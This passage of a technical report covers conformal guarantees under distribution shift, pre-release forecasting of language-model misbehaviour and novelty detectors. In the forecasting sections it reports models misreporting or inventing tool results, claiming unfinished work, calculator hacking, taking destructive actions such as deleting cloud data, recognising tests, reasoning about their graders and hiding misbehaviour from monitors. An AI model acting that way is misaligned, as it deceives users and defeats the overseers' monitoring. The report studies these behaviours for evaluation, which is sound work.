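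An assumption about the shift can rule out one of the two populations. Under covariate shift, haze would mean the same as before, so old hazy scans, if there were any, could be used to learn what it means. Under label shift, pneumonia could not start to look hazy. The theorem therefore does not contradict the guarantees for weighting or label-shift correction, and it does not imply that methods without labels fail on every real shift.

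Han and colleagues also measured coverage for each class when thresholds were calibrated on old labelled data. They calibrated on clip art of everyday objects in 65 classes and tested on photographs. With one threshold for all classes, average coverage was 98.1%, above the 90% target, but the worst class had only 19.2%. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class to 86.4% and roughly doubled the average prediction set, from 1.6 labels to 3.3. Separate thresholds did not help in a test on recognising human actions after the sensor changed. Average coverage there was about 50% with either method, and coverage of the worst class was almost zero.

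Labels from the new population solve the problem, but developers need them for every class. Han and colleagues' method needs at least 51 labelled cases per diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage for all of five diagnoses simultaneously, with 95% confidence. If a diagnosis has fewer, the method includes it in every set. Finding 51 cases of a disease that affects 1% of patients would take about 5,100 randomly chosen scans. Halving the permitted error in a threshold takes about four times as many labels. In an experiment with 60 actions, the minimum was 74 cases per class. The experiment also compared the method with ordinary calibration on the same labels, which offers no such joint guarantee. The method's sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 cases per class and 2.25 times as large with 149.

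### Supply-chain predictions during COVID-19

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured how coverage changed during the pandemic on eight tasks from one collection of supply-chain records. Each task was to predict a detail of an order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained ensembles of decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The table gives averages over 50 training runs with different random seeds.

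| Detail to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms (whole order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms (single item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
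| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

Coverage in the calibration period gave little warning of these differences. Coverage on the payment terms and plant tasks started within two percentage points of each other and ended 68 points apart. Three standard tests detected distribution shift on all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. On the three tasks that failed worst, the models also became more confident, so a monitor based on rising uncertainty would have missed these failures.

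The pandemic may not be the whole explanation. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test periods. A model that depends on such a number is fragile in any year. But when Lee repeated the exercise on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than two percentage points. This suggests that 2020 was unusual, although the earlier models also had a different training period.

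Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, but it made the prediction sets much larger. For shipping condition, the sets grew to about 30% of the 45 possible answers. For sales group, they contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, or at least 340 groups, which is too many to help anyone processing an order. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition, in a single run, but only from 0% to 2% for sales group.

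Lee proposes a warning sign that developers can compute before release, the share of a model's total feature importance that comes from its most important input. Across the eight supply-chain tasks and eight others, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. The 40% cut-off is less well supported, because Lee chose it using the supply-chain tasks. Only two of the other tasks lost more than 15 points of coverage, and the cut-off flagged one of them. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks, so the measure is of little use for a scan reader.

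### Changed settings with the same questions

Coverage can collapse even when the population has not changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* tested eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. Operators often lower the precision to save memory, and temperature controls how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely answers.

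Lowering a model's temperature can make a previously calibrated threshold exclude a correct answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and the third answer is correct. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If each answer's score is one minus its probability, the third answer's score rises from 0.80 to 0.89. A threshold of 0.85, calibrated at the higher temperature, would now exclude it.

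In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same settings, 63.9% across the other 11 calibration settings, and 50.8% with each model's worst setting. The effect was smaller on a test of common sense, where the three averages were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%, and on a dataset of phone commands, where most models stayed within a few points of the target. A mismatch sometimes raised coverage, so developers cannot assume that a particular change is harmless or always has the same effect.

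Importance weighting would not have detected any of this, because the questions had not changed and every weight would be 1. If operators know the new settings, they can rerun the old calibration questions under them and compute a new threshold without new labels. If the settings may vary without notice, operators can calibrate under each setting and use the highest threshold. Using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases. The prediction sets sometimes barely grew, but for one model sorting text into 14 categories, the average set grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0.

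### Using the model's own answers, or a few new labels

Pseudo-calibration treats the classifier's answers on new, unlabelled cases as if they were correct and calibrates on them. Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least

1 − α − (old loss) − (size of the shift),

where the old loss also penalises correct answers that the classifier gave with little margin, and the shift is measured by its greatest effect on the score. With a target of 80%, an old loss of 10% and a shift of 15%, the guarantee is only 55%. The bound still needs an outside limit on the shift, as Han and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect. The basic method also performs poorly in practice. It gives each case at most one answer, ties aside, so its coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

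Siahkali and colleagues improve basic pseudo-calibration by replacing the classifier's answer with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. On moderately distorted CIFAR-10 images, with a target of 80% coverage, the old threshold covered 51.5% and basic pseudo-calibration 49.5%. The improved method covered 90.9%, but its sets averaged 3.8 labels, compared with 2.3 for calibration on true labels. On the most distorted handwritten digits, it covered only 52.5%. The method is a reasonable stopgap while a hospital waits for diagnoses, but it does not guarantee the target coverage.

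A small labelled sample from the new population is enough to guarantee average coverage there, whatever the shift. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use part of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the old model's answer is right. They use the audit model's output to correct the old model's probabilities, then calibrate on the rest of the sample. The guarantee holds because the calibration cases come from the new population.

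One test used a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from a single hospital. In the new population, 90% of the images came from that hospital and 10% from another. With 2,000 labelled images, standard and audited prediction sets both had 90% coverage overall. Among the images on which the old model was least reliable, coverage was 24.1% for standard sets and 89.7% for audited ones. The two kinds of set had nearly the same average size over all images.

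Auditing had a smaller advantage over retraining the model. The retrained model's sets covered 91.1% of the least reliable group and were about 10% larger on average. With only 500 labels, the audited sets covered 78.8% of this group, while the retrained model's sets covered 88.8%. On CIFAR-10 with some corrupted images, auditing nearly doubled the average set size, from 1.9 labels to 3.5. Auditing is therefore most attractive when retraining is difficult and there are enough labels to train a good audit model.

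### Checks before relying on a transferred guarantee

The easiest check is whether the software has changed since calibration. The developers should confirm that the model, its numerical precision, its temperature and any image processing are the same. If anything differs, they should rerun the stored calibration cases and recompute the threshold before looking for changes in the population.

They should then write down what has changed and which assumption connects the old cases to the new ones. More referrals of patients with old lung disease might justify importance weighting, while a new grading scale would justify neither weighting nor a label-shift correction. Unlabelled cases can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the new distribution of the classifier's outputs must be a mixture of the old distributions for each class, so if no mixture fits well, the developers can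 rule out label shift. A good fit does not prove label shift, as the example of the scanner that raised false positives shows. For importance weighting, the developers should also report the effective sample size and the largest weight, because an effective size of 55 means the guarantee depends on only a few dozen cases.

Whatever the assumption, a small labelled sample from the new population is worth collecting. Suppose the developers label 100 scans from the lung clinic and reject the old guarantee of 90% coverage if the prediction sets miss 16 or more diagnoses. If coverage is still 90%, they will wrongly reject the guarantee about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 80%, they will correctly reject it about 87% of the time. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because 15 misses in 100 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 22%. If the guarantee covers each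 disease separately, the developers need to count misses separately for each disease.

The labelled scans must be a random sample of the new population. Hospitals tend to get the earliest and firmest diagnoses for patients whose scans looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and coverage among those patients may differ greatly from coverage among everyone else.

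## Forecasting how a language model will behave after release

Checking a guarantee on a new population requires labelled cases from that population, and a company about to release a language model has none. It has millions of past conversations, but an older model wrote the replies. It also has to watch for many kinds of misbehaviour, from invented facts to help with violence, some of which appear in only a few replies per 100,000. Some developers have therefore begun to forecast rates of misbehaviour before release and check the forecasts afterwards.

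### Why ordinary evaluations do not give deployment rates

Safety evaluations mostly use prompts that testers wrote or selected because the prompts tend to cause failures. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they produce failure rates far above those in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives both rates for harassment. On challenging prompts taken from real use, 17.8% of the model's replies broke the company's harassment rules. On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the estimate was 0.056%, about 300 times lower.

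Evaluations also cover only the failures somebody thought to test for. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. OpenAI now calls this behaviour calculator hacking, but was not tracking it at the time.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on its test results will underestimate how often it misbehaves after release. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 1% of cases. If it recognises 99% of the test cases, the measured rate will be 0.01%, a hundred times too low, and adding more test cases of the same kind won't correct the error.

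Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real conversations. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary evaluations, and for 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. This doesn't prove that the model thinks about being tested during the test itself. But in two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

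### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid all three problems by replaying real conversations with the new model. Their method, deployment simulation, has six steps:

1. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
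3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developers' list.
4. The developers write grading instructions for every kind on the list, then freeze them.
5. A grader, which is another language model, applies the instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader scores the new model's real replies, and the developers compare the two rates.

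The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown problems in real conversations by having a model look for users who become annoyed or upset. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The audit can't use this method because no user reacts to the simulated reply, so it has to judge the reply itself.

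The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployed reasoning models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. The study excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

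The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed its predictions and scoring rules in a public registry on March 6, before release. It then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simplest test is whether a forecast gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts in the nine harmful-content categories that have such prompts. Across three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

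Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they could not reveal a change. The gap was also smaller over all 27 changes, large and small, where the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse, as this selection shows.

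| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst error was on calculator hacking. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the actual rate was more than triple GPT-5.2's and 21 times higher than forecast.

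A forecast is useful only if it beats a cheaper one, and the cheapest is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team had committed to comparing the two with a score that measures how surprising the observed count is under each forecast:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). The preregistered test therefore gave no evidence that the simulation was the better forecaster.

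The simulation came out behind overall because of one category, fabricated facts. Its loss there was larger than its total deficit across all 20 categories, so it would have been ahead without that category. It would have been much further behind without its best category, misreported tool results. Twenty categories and one release are too few to tell which method forecasts better.

The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is encouraging because developers care most about large changes, but they do not know before release which categories will change.

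The simulation also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues treat this result as unconfirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users start having different conversations. To separate these causes, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time starting from real GPT-5.4 conversations. The model and the conversations were now the same as in deployment, so any difference from the real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. The difference between the two simulations showed the effect of the change in conversations.

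Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from what it used for real traffic, which it has since corrected. Changing the inference settings can similarly invalidate a calibrated threshold, even when the questions stay the same.

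The error from changing conversations is smaller but may be harder to remove. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week while the same model was in use than they did from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The team concluded that forecasts should probably start from the most recent conversations, although its own used conversations from a longer period.

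Improving the simulation also makes it harder to build a track record for its forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly score its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. The card instead reports how closely the new version reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates of harmful content and misaligned behaviour, with median errors of a factor of 1.2 and 1.5 respectively. These figures measure only the environment error, since the conversations were GPT-5.5's own.

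The audit also has a short record. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was the only important new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Retrospectively finding one fairly common behaviour provides little evidence of how often the audit would miss a rarer one.

### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may read files, run commands and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Developers cannot let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

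To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After these additions, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

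GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was forecast to take seriously unwanted actions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. But some of the simulated tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made the forecast easier.

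OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar exercise on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, simulated and real conversations produced similar rates of test awareness.

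Suspicion may have only a small effect on the Astra forecast. If suspicion were spread evenly over the tasks and Astra never misbehaved when suspicious, a suspicion rate of 9.6% would hide only about a tenth of the misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading or monitoring, was almost the same in simulation and real use.

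All these checks rely on what the model writes. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it, so unwritten suspicion could be more common than the 9.6% suggests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found voiced awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs in its own tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only a few days for testing.

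### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who received free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their chats. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

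Auditors usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell roughly which problems are common, but not to verify a company's figure, such as 8.6 per 100,000.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate its experiments can practically measure is about one case in 200,000 messages. A behaviour ten times rarer may never appear in the simulation and still occur every day in a popular product. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI developer Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such behaviours before anyone has seen one.

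A language model can give different replies to the same query. A query that produces a refusal nearly every time may produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by sampling many replies. For one exact wording of the reply, they can instead calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token.

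The next step is to work out how high the highest elicitation probability will be among many more queries than the developers can test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

The highest of n scores should lie near the level that a share 1/n of queries exceeds. Setting the probability to 1/n gives

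ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The straight line means that −ln p, where p is the probability, shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose developers test a chatbot on 1,000 queries that ask for a dangerous recipe. The highest elicitation probability is 10⁻³, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁵, and the others lie on the line between them. The tenth highest marks the top 1% of queries and the highest marks the top 0.1%, so making the query ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. Multiplying by 0.6 again gives −1.8, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.6%. For the worst of 100,000, the exponent is −1.08 and the probability is about 8.3%. The formula gives the same answer with a ≈ −4.5 and b ≈ −15.6.

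If the developers had sampled one reply to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing the recipe. With 100,000 queries, the same line gives a better than even chance that at least one reply contains it, although no single query is likely to produce it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts must have missed by a factor of 100 or more. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the new method's were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

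The method was more accurate at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a set elicitation probability, where it was off by an average factor of six or seven. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, its forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

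The forecast depends critically on the assumption of a straight line. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, but ten points are too few to test that assumption well. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the invented chatbot give the recipe every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the phrase's effect. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 8.3%, although the true highest probability would most likely be 100%.

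The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. People looking for a dangerous recipe are likely to try another approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test this case. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries.

### What would turn a forecast into a bound

Deployment simulation and extreme-value extrapolation produce forecasts with a track record, but they guarantee nothing about the next release. A forecaster who has usually been right within a factor of 1.5 can still be wrong by a factor of 21, and neither method provides a confidence level that covers such errors.

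Williams and colleagues preregistered one claim that resembles a bound, which was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in 0.00286% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would rise to 5%. The audit found no such behaviours.

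This bound holds only if the audit notices every new behaviour that appears at least ten times. OpenAI's test of a different monitor, used on GPT-5.5's coding tasks, casts some doubt on that. When OpenAI removed a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it still rated 95% of them as at least moderate. The preregistered bound also depends on real replies collected after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

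A bound computed before release would have to account for every difference between simulation and real use. For GPT-6 Astra, 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks give an exact binomial upper bound of about 0.084% on the flag rate, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to simulated tasks of the same kind. To extend it to real use, OpenAI would need limits on how much future tasks can differ from past ones, how much the simulated tools change the model's behaviour, and how many serious cases the monitor misses. Even small allowances for these would far exceed the original figure. If 1% of future tasks could differ in any way, the bound would rise to about 1.1%.

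A limited release would remove some of these gaps. If a company gave the new model to a random share of its users, the conversations and tools would be real, and the company could use a random sample of replies to calculate an ordinary statistical bound on the rate of flagged replies. By the rule of three, 100,000 independently sampled replies without a flag would put that rate below 0.003% with 95% confidence. The company would still need to know how often the grader misses a case, and the bound would hold only while users kept making the same kinds of requests.

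For the rarest behaviours, developers would have to replace the assumed straight line with a result they can prove. Without any assumption about the tail, testing 1,000 randomly chosen queries shows with 95% confidence only that at most 0.3% of all queries have a higher elicitation probability than the worst one tested. Among 100,000 queries, about 300 could therefore exceed that probability, and the test puts no limit on how high theirs might be.

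## Building a detector for novel inputs

The bounds and forecasts described so far apply only to the kinds of input that developers sampled. To catch other kinds, developers can add a detector, which computes a novelty score for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The invented classifier's developers need a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar scans, and a threshold high enough that radiologists don't get too many false alarms.

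### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The cheapest scores use numbers that the classifier produces anyway. Its last layer gives each class c a number L_c, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(L_c) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. One minus this probability serves as a novelty score, on the theory that a classifier is less sure of itself on unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

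E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(L_c).

Both scores take almost no extra time, memory or data.

Suppose the five-diagnosis version of the invented classifier receives a scan of a new disease and produces logits of 3, 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7, 1, 1 and 0.4, which add up to 25.2. The largest probability is 20.1/25.2 = 0.80, so the softmax score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The energy is −ln 25.2 = −3.2. If a familiar pneumonia scan produces logits of 8, 6, 5, 5 and 4, each is five higher than before, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The softmax score is therefore still 0.20, but the energy is −8.2, so only the energy distinguishes the two scans.

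Energy helps only if novel inputs produce smaller logits, and whether they do varies between networks. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors on 11 public classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured AUC (called AUROC in this literature), which is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUC for energy ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the classifiers.

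### Scores from distances between features

Just before the logits, a network represents each input as a list of features, φ(x). Distance scores measure how far these features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary together within classes:

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

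The score is the smallest d_c. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A scan that differs from the nearest class mean by 2 on the first feature and 1.5 on the second has a score of (2/2)² + (1.5/0.5)² = 10. A scan that differs by 4 on the first feature alone is farther away in plain distance but scores only (4/2)² = 4, because familiar scans often vary that much on that feature.

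The original version of this score performed badly on ImageNet in a large comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*. On the harder novel images its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than chance. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature list to the same length, and it is now among the strongest simple detectors. Lee and Kang improve on it with VarRatio, which also considers how much the distances to the different classes vary:

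S(x) = ln(min_c d_c) − ln(Var_c d_c).

A scan scores high if it is far from its nearest class and almost equally far from all the others. The score has no constant to tune.

Nearest-neighbour scores measure an input's distance to the kth closest training example rather than to class means. This suits classes that form irregular clusters, but the detector has to store and search the training features. With 100,000 training scans and 2,048 features of four bytes each, the invented classifier would need about 820 megabytes of storage, compared with 17 for the Mahalanobis score. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods, including nearest neighbours, can take orders of magnitude longer than the fastest scores. They also warn that stored features may expose training data to privacy attacks, which matters if the data come from patients.

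### Scores that need another model or example outliers

Density methods fit a model of the probability p(x) of each input and use −ln p(x) as the score. They need no class labels. However, deep generative models sometimes assign high probability to inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem among the field's paradoxes.

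Reconstruction methods train a second network to compress an input x and rebuild it as x̂. The network should be worse at rebuilding inputs unlike its training data, so the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is used as the novelty score. Newer methods add noise to an image and use a diffusion model to restore it, which requires running an image generator for every input.

In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues tested reconstruction error on small images. With a network trained on black-and-white handwritten digits, the AUROC was almost 1 for digits on coloured backgrounds and for photographed house numbers. For classes missing from the training data, it ranged from about 0.68 to 0.94 across three experiments. Reconstruction error therefore seems better at detecting a change of style than a new kind of object.

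Another approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. The developers add example outliers and penalise the classifier for favouring any class on them, so the total loss is

(loss on familiar examples) + λ × (average of −ln p_c over all classes, on outliers).

The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. It raised the AUROC to 0.88 for novel images that resembled the familiar ones. The best score computed from an ordinary classifier reached 0.81. On less similar novel images, outlier exposure reached only 0.81 and scored lower than several methods that used no outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training outliers, which resembled one of the test sets.

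Developers without real outliers can synthesise them, for instance by sampling unlikely points in feature space. One such method, VOS, had an AUROC of 0.81 on both groups of CIFAR-100 test images. The energy score on an ordinary classifier performed about the same, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80.

Example outliers can also make a detector look much better than it is. Lee and Kang fitted a linear score to ImageNet classifiers' features, using familiar images and half of a set of novel ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the score missed 5% of the other half, but it missed 35% when they fitted it on the other novel datasets instead. The first score had learned how one particular dataset differs from familiar images. Developers should therefore test a fitted detector on whole datasets that were left out of the fitting. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation.

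A detector built on a vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches images with text, can use written descriptions of classes instead of labelled images. It compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. An image that matches the negative texts better gets a high novelty score. Someone has to choose the texts, and the model must match images and text well in the subject area. A general model may recognise thousands of animals but be unable to match an image of a rare lung disease with the disease's name.

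### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

Whatever the score, developers can control the false alarm rate with the rank argument behind conformal prediction. They set aside n familiar inputs for calibration and compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

where s(x) is the new input's novelty score. The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α. Suppose 29 of 999 calibration scans score at least as high as a new scan. Its p-value is 30/1,000 = 0.03, which triggers an alarm at α = 0.05. If a new scan is exchangeable with the calibration scans and there are no ties, its chance of a false alarm is exactly 5%. The calibration scans need no diagnoses, but they must all be familiar.

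*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states that, in general, the false alarm probability lies between ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) and α, where n is the number of calibration scans and the brackets mean rounding down. With 18 scans and α = 0.05, the lower limit is zero. The smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above α, so the detector can never raise an alarm. A false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 scans.

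Like coverage, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With one fixed set of 999 scans, the rate usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) constructs adjusted p-values that, with high probability, are valid for the calibration set at hand and for every α at once. For a single α, the binomial calculation is enough. An alarm cut-off of about 0.039 gives the developers 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

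Someone who has to check every alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for controlling this share, works with conformal p-values. For a batch of m scans, the detector sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k scans with the smallest p-values. The expected share of false alarms is then at most q. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share as well as its average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can require very small p-values. To flag a single novel scan in a batch of 1,000 with q = 10%, the detector needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration scans.

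None of these guarantees limits how many novel inputs the detector misses. If the score were a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would miss 95% of novel scans. To cap misses at 5%, developers would need to know the score that 95% of novel inputs exceed. But they have no labelled examples of unknown classes, as Dietterich (2021) points out in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

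### When developers can bound the misses

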